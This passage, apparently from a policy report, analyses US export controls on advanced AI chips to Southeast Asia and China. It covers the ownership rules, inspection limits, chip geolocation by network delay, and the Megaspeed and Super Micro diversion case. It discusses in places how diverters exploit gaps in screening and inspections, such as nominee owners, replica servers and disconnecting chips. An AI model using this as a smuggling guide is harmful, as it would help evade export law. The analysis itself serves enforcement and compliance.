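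The rule is not currently in force. It applied for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. Thompson Hine notes that the White House presented the suspension as part of an agreement with China, although it covered affiliates in every country. Just before the year ended, BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Its notice gave no reason for the short extension, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects it with that truce. Unless BIS acts again, the rule will return in January 2027 in its original form. BIS has put off considering the public comments on the rule until a later rulemaking.

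A seller can't ignore listed owners while the affiliates rule is suspended. Kharon, a company that sells screening data, pointed out in November 2025 that BIS was still enforcing its other rules against shell structures and front companies. For AI chips, the headquarters test already covers most subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. The suspension matters more for joint ventures, such as the buyer with the 30% and 25% holdings, and for subsidiaries of listed companies based outside the restricted countries. If the joint venture is headquartered in Malaysia and has no single parent, the headquarters test may not apply, and for now the affiliates rule doesn't either.

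### The rule of 19 November 2026

The newest rule makes ownership matter in two more ways. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

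One change requires a licence for chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, where the Bureau of Industry and Security considers the diversion risk unacceptable. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the State Department or the national security adviser. A country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system, so its government has a reason to police buyers too.

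The exclusion for buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent comes with a reporting duty, which Morrison Foerster says falls on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips. BIS therefore gets a report of a sale it hasn't reviewed in advance. It got no such report under the old arrangement for Singapore and Malaysia.

Because of the exclusion, a seller to Malaysia that wants to avoid a licence application now has to show that the buyer has an American parent, whereas before November it mainly had to rule out a Chinese one. The new test is better in one respect, because a buyer whose ownership is unclear no longer gets the benefit of the doubt. But it also makes a false claim to an American parent more useful, and a seller would have to distinguish a working head office in Texas from a company that exists there only on paper.

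Chip exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories must also find out whether anyone from the restricted countries owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. This is wider than the headquarters test. The seller now has to look for a Chinese investor who owns 20% of a Malaysian cloud company, or a Chinese citizen who controls it through an agreement with the shareholders, even though neither is its parent. Finding one doesn't automatically create a licence requirement, because that depends on where the company or its parent has its headquarters. The seller would instead have to treat the finding as evidence about where the chips might go and who might use them.

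The final control covers data centers that supply more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from the restricted countries. It applies anywhere abroad if the seller has "knowledge" that the chips are for such a data center, and BIS will consider licence applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products for shoppers or posts for social media users.

Data centers that were already above the limit when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of such earlier arrangements open to dispute.

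The rule seems to have had an effect before any case reached court. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. It adds that some data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and that banks have put loans for related projects on hold. An operator's choice of tenants can therefore now affect its access to loans as well as chips.

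### How many chips make 12,000,000 TPP

The limit is fixed, so it equals fewer chips as chips get faster. It equals about 758 H200s. The table gives the equivalent for later Nvidia chips, based on advertised speeds that exclude the speedup from skipping zeros.

| Chip | Peak rate, in trillions of operations per second | TPP per chip | Chips at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1,979 on 8-bit numbers | 15,832 | 758 |
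| B200 | About 4,500 on 8-bit numbers | About 36,000 | About 333 |
| B300 | Up to 15,000 on 4-bit numbers | Up to 60,000 | About 200 |
| Rubin | 35,000 to 50,000 on 4-bit numbers | 140,000 to 200,000 | About 60 to 86 |

The B200 and B300 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and Rubin is the next one. The last row has a range because Nvidia advertises one speed for training on Rubin and a higher one for running finished models. Nvidia sells Rubin chips in racks of 72, so one rack is either just under the limit or above it, depending on which speed is used. With the B300, the limit is about 25 eight-chip servers.

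Even the limit for H200s allows a good deal of work. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The H800 does the basic arithmetic of training at about the same speed as an H200. With 758 chips, the run would have taken:

**2,800,000 ÷ 758 ≈ 3,700 hours, or about five months**

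The leading models of 2026 need far more computing power than that. Still, a Chinese developer could train a model like V3 on rented chips in Malaysia without taking the data center over the limit, though training would take longer than it took DeepSeek.

The law firm Morrison Foerster reads the limit as a total for the whole data center and any sites linked to it. If that reading is right, an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips equally among ten Chinese customers. The firm advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

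Nvidia has reportedly set its own limit, a quota of 51% non-Chinese business for its cloud partners abroad (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). Like the legal limit, the quota depends on whom a cloud company serves, regardless of who owns it, but it is a percentage rather than a fixed amount. If the quota applies to computing power, a data center with 8,000 B200s, or 288 million TPP, could rent 49% of its capacity to Chinese customers. That is about 141 million TPP, nearly twelve times the legal limit, so a partner that meets Nvidia's quota may still need a licence from BIS. A small data center with 300 B200s could rent all of them to Chinese customers and stay under the legal limit, but it would fail the quota.

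### What company registers reveal

To apply any of these ownership rules, a seller needs to find the beneficial owner, the person who actually owns or controls a company, regardless of who is listed on paper. Singapore, Malaysia and Hong Kong all require companies to identify their beneficial owners, but none of the three lets an American server maker look them up.

| Place | What anyone can look up | Record of beneficial owners | Who can use that record |
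|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Directors and registered shareholders | Companies file it with a central register; the share threshold is more than 25% | Public agencies |
| Malaysia | Directors and registered shareholders | Companies file it with the Companies Commission; the share threshold is 20% | Mainly public authorities; not the general public |
| Hong Kong | Directors and registered shareholders | Each company keeps its own; the share threshold is more than 25% | Mainly law enforcement officers |
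| United States | Varies by state; often no owners at all | Companies formed in the US have been exempt from federal reporting since March 2025 | Mainly public authorities, for the foreign companies that still report |

The public can see only a company's registered shareholders, so if a lawyer holds shares for a client, the lawyer's name appears on the list. Singapore has gone furthest in making such arrangements visible. Since June 2025, companies there have had to tell the registry which of their directors and shareholders are nominees, meaning people who act for someone else. The public can see who is a nominee, but only public agencies can see whom they act for. A seller can use this information to decide which buyers to question further, but has to rely on the buyers for answers.

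Malaysia's central reporting requirement for company ownership dates only from April 2024, when an amendment to its Companies Act took effect. Hong Kong has required companies to keep a register of significant controllers since March 2018, but they keep it at their own offices or another address in the city instead of filing it with the government. An officer therefore can't trace one person across many Hong Kong companies with a single search of these registers.

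The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to a planned federal database at the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. The requirement now covers only foreign companies that register to do business in a state, and even they don't have to report owners who are US persons. State registers seldom supply the missing information. Delaware, for instance, doesn't ask a limited liability company to name its members when it forms. Of the four places, the United States now collects the least about its own companies, which is a problem when a buyer is exempt from the new licence requirement because its parent is American.

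Even an official with full access would see only what companies reported about themselves. The thresholds also leave gaps. If three listed companies each owned 20% of a Singapore buyer, their combined 60% would be enough for the affiliates rule, but none of them would cross the 25% threshold for shares in the register of controllers. The seller could find them in the ordinary shareholder list if they held the shares in their own names, but might not find them in either record if they used nominees.

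As a condition of sale, a seller can require a certified ownership chart, identity documents for the people at the top of it, and a statement from each registered shareholder about whether it holds the shares for itself. An honest buyer can usually provide these within days. A buyer can still lie, but more people then have to sign false statements, and each signed statement is evidence if the scheme is discovered.

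### Control without ownership

A complete and accurate shareholder list can still give the wrong idea of who runs a company, partly because a director may have the title but little control. Every Singapore company must have at least one director who lives there, so foreign owners commonly and legally hire a local resident from a corporate services firm. That director may know little about the business and simply sign what the owners send. In that case, a seller that interviews the director and checks their name against the Entity List learns almost nothing about who decides where the servers go.

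Loans and contracts can also give control. Suppose a Malaysian couple owns all of a cloud company that has $1 million of its own and borrows $18 million from a firm in Shenzhen to buy servers. The lender has no shares, so its ownership is zero under every percentage test. But the loan agreement could let it approve the company's customers, replace its managers or take the servers if a payment is late. A customer contract can have the same effect, for example if one customer reserves all the capacity for five years and decides where the servers go. Such control is common in legitimate business. Many Chinese internet companies listed abroad control parts of their operations in China through contracts, because Chinese law limits foreign ownership in their industries.

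The November rule's reference to "control" gives a seller a reason to ask for loan agreements and large customer contracts, which don't appear in a shareholder list. The seller then has to judge whether their terms amount to control, because no percentage separates a lender's normal protections from control. A lender in Shenzhen that can veto the buyer's customers is a strong warning sign, but an ordinary bank also restricts what a borrower can do with its collateral.

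Holdings just below a threshold raise a similar problem. If a listed company owns 49% of a buyer and one of its former managers owns 2%, the two can outvote everyone else. The affiliates rule, if it were in force, would count only the 49%, unless the seller could show that the manager held the 2% for the listed company. BIS designed the rule to add up the shares of listed owners, so a listed company couldn't avoid it by splitting a holding with another listed company, but might avoid it by splitting the holding with a friendly person who isn't on any list.

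Some gaps depend on where the sale takes place. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. The new controls apply to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so they don't cover a sale from one American address to another. Nanos and colleagues also identify a loophole that import statistics don't capture, in which Malaysian companies own chips and rent them out remotely.

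The hardest case for ownership tracing is a buyer with no ownership link to the final user. Example Cloud had one shareholder. Suppose he owned the company outright, with no nominee arrangement or secret agreement over the shares, and the final user in China was only a customer. The seller could have traced the ownership perfectly through public registers and correctly recorded "no Chinese parent". The sale was still illegal without a licence because the servers were going to China. Their destination was part of the arrangement between Example Cloud and its customer, so the seller's only remaining chance to discover it was to find out where the servers went after delivery.

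## Checking the chips after delivery

Example Cloud, the hypothetical front company in Kuala Lumpur, had rented only enough power in Johor for four of its 64 servers. A visitor who asked to see all 64 would have uncovered the scheme in an afternoon. But someone has to make that visit, get into the building, and be able to tell those servers from other machines.

### Visits by US officials

In an end-use check, officials visit a buyer to confirm who has the goods and how they are using them. BIS makes pre-licence checks while considering a licence application, to find out whether the buyer is genuine. It makes post-shipment verifications after export, and these can also cover goods that needed no licence, according to BIS's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program*. Now that most chip sales to Singapore and Malaysia need a licence, officials can visit those buyers before the servers leave the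 factory as well as after delivery.

*Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, describes how BIS arranges visits to check on goods that it wants to keep from Russia and Belarus. A BIS specialist searches shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports for risky shipments and submits a proposed check for approval. The specialist then notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer, a BIS agent based at a US embassy or consulate, agrees a date and usually makes the visit, but other Commerce Department staff do some of the checks. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in a report on firearms exports that without guidance for these other staff, BIS couldn't be sure they were qualified or impartial.

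The host government has to agree to an inspection because an American official has no legal power to enter a building in Malaysia or China. In China, Commerce Ministry officials arrange the visits and come along, which gives the company warning. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, since otherwise the company can move incriminating things off the site. The company could also use the time to bring in servers, for example by borrowing them from another tenant.

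Before the visit, the specialist tries to get papers from the exporter, such as the licence, the invoice, the air waybill and a description or photograph of the product. At the site, the officer tries to account for the goods and see what the company is doing with them. The papers don't necessarily include serial numbers, so the officer may arrive knowing that the building should contain 64 servers of a certain model, but not which 64.

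The officer recommends a rating of favorable, unfavorable or unverified. "Unfavorable" means the officer found signs of misuse or diversion. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, for instance because the company refused access or nobody could find it. In both cases BIS is supposed to put the company on an internal watch list, which flags its future licence applications. An unfavorable rating should also lead to an investigation, and an unverified one can put the company on the public Unverified List. A company on the Unverified List can't receive goods under licence exceptions and has to sign a statement about end use before anyone ships it controlled goods that don't need a licence.

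If the host government prevents the check, BIS follows a timetable it announced in October 2022. It can put the company on the Unverified List after 60 days of delay and move it to the Entity List after another 60. In December 2022 it moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List under this timetable, and took some two dozen Chinese companies off the Unverified List after the Chinese government allowed the visits. The threat seems to work on a government that wants its companies to keep buying American goods. But four months leaves plenty of time to move servers, which a truck can take away in a day.

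BIS doesn't always follow up on its own results. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, its officers made 676 checks, mainly related to Russia or Belarus, and BIS rated 38 of them unfavorable and 94 unverified. The Office of Inspector General found that BIS had left 15 of the 94 unverified parties off the watch list and added another 19 only after the auditors asked. Only eight of the 94 cases led to an Unverified List entry. One company ignored the request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposedly receiving the goods. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but the specialist never nominated it. A seller that later searched the government lists for that company would not have learned about the failed visit.

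### How many checks and how many officers

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. BIS's *FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) lists just over 1,440 in 60 countries for the year before. Only 54 of the 1,840 were pre-licence checks. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, so roughly one application in 560 led to a visit before shipment.

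Export control officers made about 88% of the visits. BIS had 12 of these officers overseas in mid-2025, which works out at about 135 visits each per year, on top of their work with local companies and governments. In *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that there were 25 enforcement officials overseas by July 2026 and asked for money to raise the number to 65. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* (2026) describes the request as one for 40 more export control officers, which suggests that the existing 25 are also export control officers.

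BIS's undated description of the program lists one officer in Singapore. BIS's *ECO* page says that office covers Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand. Four of these are among the five countries that BIS singled out for diversion risk in November 2026. Kessler gave no breakdown by city, so the Singapore office may have grown. If it still has one officer who makes the average of 135 visits, those visits have to cover every kind of controlled good, from aircraft parts to AI servers, in eight countries.

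Checks on goods sent to China are also rare. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment verifications for about 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, or one in about 14,600. The ratio makes coverage look worse than it was, since the total includes ordinary goods that BIS has little reason to check. But 99 of the 642 were still open in the BIS computer system, and nobody had carried out 23 of those, which BIS managers learned from the auditors.

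The shipments BIS chooses to check depend a lot on which specialist is choosing. The specialists search millions of records by hand. Auditors who examined the Russia checks found that one specialist looked at shipments up to 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. Even a year is late for AI servers, because a front company could have received the machines, sold them and closed by then.

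### Visits by the seller

A seller's right to visit a customer's site comes from their contract. If the contract has no audit clause, the customer can refuse, and the seller's main recourse is to stop supplying that customer. A useful clause would let the seller or an outside auditor visit at short notice, read serial numbers and switch machines on. It would also cover any site the customer later moves the servers to.

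The customer may not be the company that has the servers. If a server maker sells to a reseller in Singapore, and the reseller's contract with the cloud company has no audit clause, the server maker can visit the reseller's office but has no right to enter the data center. The server maker's contract therefore has to require the reseller to put the same audit clause in its contract with the cloud company. If the cloud company rents its space, the data center operator has to consent too, because other tenants keep their machines in the same building.

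A seller with these rights has some advantages over an export control officer. It doesn't normally have to arrange each visit with the host government, and it can return as often as the contract allows. Its engineers know the product, while an officer may inspect machine tools one week and servers the next. The seller also has routine reasons to visit, such as installation and repairs. This is partly why BIS considers it a red flag when a customer declines routine installation.

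The seller's own checks are less reliable because it has a stake in the result. It loses future sales if it accuses a good customer, and an outside auditor may hope for more work from the seller. Finding servers missing also creates legal duties, because the seller may then have "knowledge" of a violation, and US export law prohibits it from servicing goods that it knows someone has diverted. A seller that never checks avoids that problem for a while, although BIS can treat wilful avoidance as knowledge.

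The official and the seller also have different information. BIS has intelligence reports and every exporter's shipping records, but may lack the chips' serial numbers. The seller has the serial numbers of the machines it sold, but knows little about what the customer bought elsewhere. They could combine this information by visiting together, or the seller could just send the official a list of serial numbers before the visit.

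### How many servers to inspect

Suppose a cloud company has bought 2,000 servers and 200 of them are missing. An inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random from the seller's records and asks to see those machines. Each has a 90% chance of being there, so the chance that all 30 are there, and that the inspector misses the gap, is about:

**0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04, or 4%**

The exact figure is slightly lower, because the inspector won't pick the same server twice. If only 20 servers are missing, each server picked has a 99% chance of being there, and the inspector has about a 74% chance of missing the loss. At the $300,000 per server assumed for Example Cloud's order, those 20 servers would be worth $6 million.

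The inspector has to draw the sample from the sales records. If the inspector picks 30 machines from the racks instead, all 30 will be there, no matter how many others are missing.

Now suppose the company has put a replica in place of each missing server, and an inspector who looks at a replica recognises it one time in ten. (Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege a deception of this kind, with dummy servers as the replicas.) With 200 replicas, each pick has a 10% chance of being a replica, so the chance of picking one and recognising it is 1%. The inspector misses all 200 about 74% of the time, the same as with 20 empty places.

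The table gives the chance that the inspector finds nothing wrong.

| What has happened to the 2,000 servers | Sample of 30 | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 are missing | 4% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 20 are missing | 74% | 36% | 4% |
| 200 are replicas | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 20 are replicas | 97% | 90% | 74% |

The rows for replicas are probably too optimistic, because they are calculated as if each item checked gave an independent chance of detection. If the replicas are all alike, an inspector who doesn't recognise the first is unlikely to recognise the thirtieth. Suppose that one inspector in ten knows how to spot these replicas and the other nine do not. Then 200 replicas will go undetected in about 90% of inspections. Checking a larger sample hardly helps, so the inspector would do better to change the test.

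### Switching the machine on

An inspector who counts servers relies on their appearance and labels, and labels are easy to copy. Switching a server on is a much harder test to pass, because an empty case won't start. The inspector can also run a short calculation to check that the server is as fast as eight H200s should be. A replica would need eight very fast chips to pass, which would defeat the purpose of making it.

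Software on the server can then list each chip's serial number, and the inspector compares these with the seller's records. This catches a company that has moved older chips into a newer case. But someone could alter the software to display the numbers the inspector expects.

Nvidia's data center chips from the H100 onwards allow a stronger test. Each contains a private key, a secret number that the chip is designed never to reveal. Nvidia certifies a matching public key, which anyone can use to check signatures made with the private key. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it, and the inspector's laptop checks the signature. A device without the private key can't produce a valid signature, and a recording of an earlier reply won't match the new number.

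The machine in front of the inspector could still pass the random number over the internet to the real chip in Shenzhen and return that chip's signature. The inspector can prevent this by first disconnecting the server from the outside network. If the whole hall were disconnected, the inspector could in principle test all 16,000 chips in the 2,000 servers over the internal network, rather than only a sample. The customer may object because its machines could not serve paying clients during the test.

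These checks rely on good serial-number records. The server maker has to record which chips went into which server and who bought it, and the customer has to report any chip or board it replaces during a repair. Otherwise an honest repair looks like diversion, and a company that has resold some chips can blame repairs for the missing ones.

Such records are also useful when a server turns up where it shouldn't be. Gigabyte presumably used them when it said the server found in Shanghai was one it had shipped to Malaysia. That was too late to keep the server out of China, but the records could still give investigators the first buyer's name.

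### Measuring distance by network delay

A seller can also test a chip's location without a visit, using the same kind of signed reply. The test has four steps:

1. A computer at a known place, say Singapore, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The computer stops the clock and checks the signature, to establish which chip replied.
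4. It converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The last step works because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back:

**greatest distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2**

If a chip replies to a test signal from Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 200 kilometres away, which is consistent with a data center in Johor. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply within 20 milliseconds rules out all of mainland China. Radio signals travel faster than signals in fibre-optic cable, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious tester would set the limit at 13 milliseconds in case someone has built a radio link.

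A fast reply shows that the chip is near, but a slow one is inconclusive because busy routers, indirect cable routes and the time the chip takes to sign its reply all add delay. If a chip in Johor replies in 30 milliseconds, for example, the tester can conclude only that it is within 3,000 kilometres, which doesn't rule out Shenzhen. To narrow the range, the tester can repeat the measurement and keep the shortest time, or measure from several cities and find the area within range of all of them. Signing time is harder to correct for. If signing takes 10 milliseconds and the tester can't safely subtract them, the maximum distance grows by 1,000 kilometres.

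The accuracy the tester needs depends on how far the chip should be from China. For Malaysia, an error of several hundred kilometres hardly matters. But Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to reply to a computer in Hanoi within 1.4 milliseconds to show it isn't in China. C4ADS traced some of its documented shipments through Vietnam, so this is a practical problem. The test is also poor at distinguishing Johor from Singapore, which are next to each other but have separate export laws.

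Passing the random number on to a chip in China doesn't defeat this test, because the longer route adds delay. A smuggler would have to extract each chip's private key and put it in a device in Johor, which is difficult. It is much easier to disconnect the chip from the internet, or to wait until it passes the test and then move it.

The test is therefore most useful if a chip's failure to reply has consequences. For example, the sales contract could require the customer to explain any chip that hasn't replied for a week. The seller would then know which machines to ask about and where to send an inspector. Some honest customers, such as banks and defence ministries, keep servers off the internet for security, and the seller would have to check those servers in person.

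### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that lets data center operators monitor the performance, temperature and power use of their Nvidia chips. It can also estimate where the chips are. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reports that customers install the software on their own machines, and that it uses data from the chips and the time they take to communicate with Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* describes the approximate result as an indication of the country. Nvidia planned to offer the location feature first on its Blackwell chips, which have better security features for this purpose than the H200's generation.

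Operators choose whether to install the software, so a front company can leave it out. The seller learns little from that, because honest operators may leave it out too. A seller could make installation a condition of sale, and then a refusal would be a warning sign.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep the software voluntary. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator questioned the company about whether its chips contain backdoors, or hidden ways around their security. Nvidia strongly denied that they do. Customers elsewhere might also hesitate to buy chips that must report their location to an American company. In a 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Cotton's office proposed encouraging trials of such features in Malaysia by offering faster customs clearance for chips that have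 them.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has been diverted, but Commerce would choose which one to use. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists site inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip among the possibilities.

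These options differ greatly in strength. If Commerce chose attestations, the Act would add little to the statements that buyers already sign. Regular inspections would be better, although Rehman objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in a March 2026 letter and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm his account. But Nvidia had announced its own location software three months before the letter, which makes "infeasible" hard to believe. "Untested" is a fairer objection, because a voluntary service for cooperative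 customers doesn't show whether tracking works when a holder wants to hide a chip.

The Act is now part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's negotiated text on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days. As of 9 December the bill was not yet law. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), the House Rules Committee was due to consider it that day, before final votes in both chambers.

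### Who uses the chips and who directs the company

Suppose Example Cloud had kept all 64 servers in Johor. An inspector could find every server, and all 512 chips could send signed replies to Singapore within 2 milliseconds every day. Both checks would give the same results even if a company in Shenzhen were using all the chips over the internet. Temperature and power readings would show that the chips were busy, but not who had sent them the work.

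To find out who uses the chips, an inspector would need the cloud company's customer contracts, invoices and login records. Even these may lead only to another front, such as a Malaysian start-up that rents the servers and passes its access to someone in China. Since November 2026, whether a large data center needs a licence can depend on who uses its chips, so inspectors have a stronger reason to ask for these records than they did when BIS designed its end-use checks.

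The checks are no better at revealing who directs the company. If a lender in Shenzhen controlled Example Cloud, the inspector would still see the right machines in the right building and meet a Malaysian director who could answer every question about them. Evidence of the lender's control would be in loan agreements, bank records and messages.

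## The Megaspeed and Super Micro cases

Prosecutors in New York have obtained messages of this kind in a real case. They allege that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, kept getting AI servers through other companies after the American server maker Super Micro refused to deal with it, and that a Super Micro co-founder helped. They also allege that he and two associates arranged to sell about $2.5 billion of servers to another company in Southeast Asia, which sent servers on to China. No jury has heard the evidence yet, but one of the four men accused has pleaded guilty.

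### Who is charged and who is not

Prosecutors announced the first charges in March 2026, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. On 8 December they added a defendant and named Megaspeed, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Each defendant faces three conspiracy counts. Conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years in prison, while conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States carry up to five years each.

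| Person or company | Role | Position on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw | Co-founder of Super Micro, and a director and senior vice president until 2026 | Charged; has pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang | Former manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office | Charged; a fugitive |
| Shuwei "Sam" Shao | Chinese businessman who owns several companies | Charged in December 2026; a fugitive |
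| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun | Broker and former Super Micro contractor | Pleaded guilty in October 2026 |
| Super Micro | Sold the servers | Not charged |
| Megaspeed | Allegedly the real buyer of some of them | Not charged; on the Entity List |
| Nvidia | Made the chips | Not charged |

The Megaspeed charges do not accuse Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of direct involvement (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026). Attorney General Todd Blanche has also said that the Justice Department has no evidence that Huang broke the law (Inquisitr, *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers*, 2026).

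Sun admitted conspiring to violate export control laws. His plea makes the prosecutors' general account more believable, but it doesn't prove what they say about the other three. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026) and can contest anything Sun says about him at trial.

### Megaspeed's owners and its money

BIS lists "7Road International" as an alias of Megaspeed's companies in Singapore and Thailand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). 7Road, a Chinese online games company, spun off Megaspeed in 2023. Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, later controlled Megaspeed, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), and was its chief executive until 2025. Prosecutors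 refer to an "Owner-1" of Megaspeed, whom a person familiar with the matter identified to Reuters as Alice Huang, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Prosecutors do not accuse her of wrongdoing in the indictment.

The headquarters test wouldn't necessarily have stopped a sale to a company like Megaspeed. If an individual owned Megaspeed and ran it from Singapore, it had no parent company in China. A seller that looked up its earlier name could have found 7Road, but 7Road was no longer its parent.

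Megaspeed's finances are harder to reconcile with the idea of an independent Singapore company. Reuters reviewed internal records of 110 contracts that Megaspeed approved in 2024 and 2025, according to The News International's *Megaspeed’s $13 billion Nvidia deals expose links to Alibaba and Inspur* (2026). The records add up to about $13.3 billion. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains that this total covers contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, rather than the value of the chips Megaspeed received, and that the records include about $300 million of cloud-services agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries.

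Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, appears often in these records. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*, puts Apex's deposits with Megaspeed at $3.6 billion. Apex also had agreements with Megaspeed for Blackwell systems and for computing capacity through 2028.

Whether these agreements were lawful depends on whether Apex was renting capacity or receiving the machines. If it was only renting capacity on machines that stayed with Megaspeed, it generally needed no licence at the time. If Megaspeed was to hand over the machines, someone would have needed a licence even for a delivery within Singapore, because Alibaba has its headquarters in China.

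A customer that has paid deposits of $3.6 billion probably has a good deal of influence over what its supplier buys and where the equipment is installed, even if it owns no shares in the supplier. A seller could have learned about the deposits only by asking Megaspeed where its money came from, and none of BIS's chip guidance suggests asking this.

The records also contain an $804 million order for GB300s, Nvidia systems from the same generation as the B300. The order went to a supplier with links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that BIS put on the Entity List in 2023. At an assumed $4 million per 72-chip rack, it would buy about 200 racks, or some 14,500 chips, which is roughly seventy times the number of B300s that a data center can now use for Chinese-headquartered customers without a licence. A server maker that screened Megaspeed as a buyer would have had no particular reason to ask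 who else was supplying it. Nvidia was better placed to see the connection, since its chips go into every such system.

### Super Micro's refusal in February 2025

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion picked up suspicious activity. The date comes from the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed*, issued in November 2026. Sellers couldn't have learned of the investigation from any public list.

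Super Micro's compliance staff made their own decision to put a hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025, and the company says it blocked Megaspeed from then on. Super Micro already had long experience with export law. Fortune (2026) reports that in 2006 it settled charges that it had sold goods knowing that export violations would occur and had misstated whether it needed a licence. It set up an in-house export control programme around that time.

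Screening worked in this case. A server maker with no power to search bank accounts or demand documents turned away Megaspeed, a large customer, four months before Nvidia did and 21 months before the government published the company's name.

Prosecutors allege that after the hold, Liaw kept working with Shao to get servers for Megaspeed and its customers in China. He had already accompanied Shao on a visit to the server maker's California office in early January 2025, according to a photo caption in the indictment that The Straits Times reproduced. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed wasn't a customer because it couldn't pass the server maker's compliance process. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

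According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Shao paid for servers, coordinated their shipment to China and used his own companies as a front. Prosecutors say one of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems.

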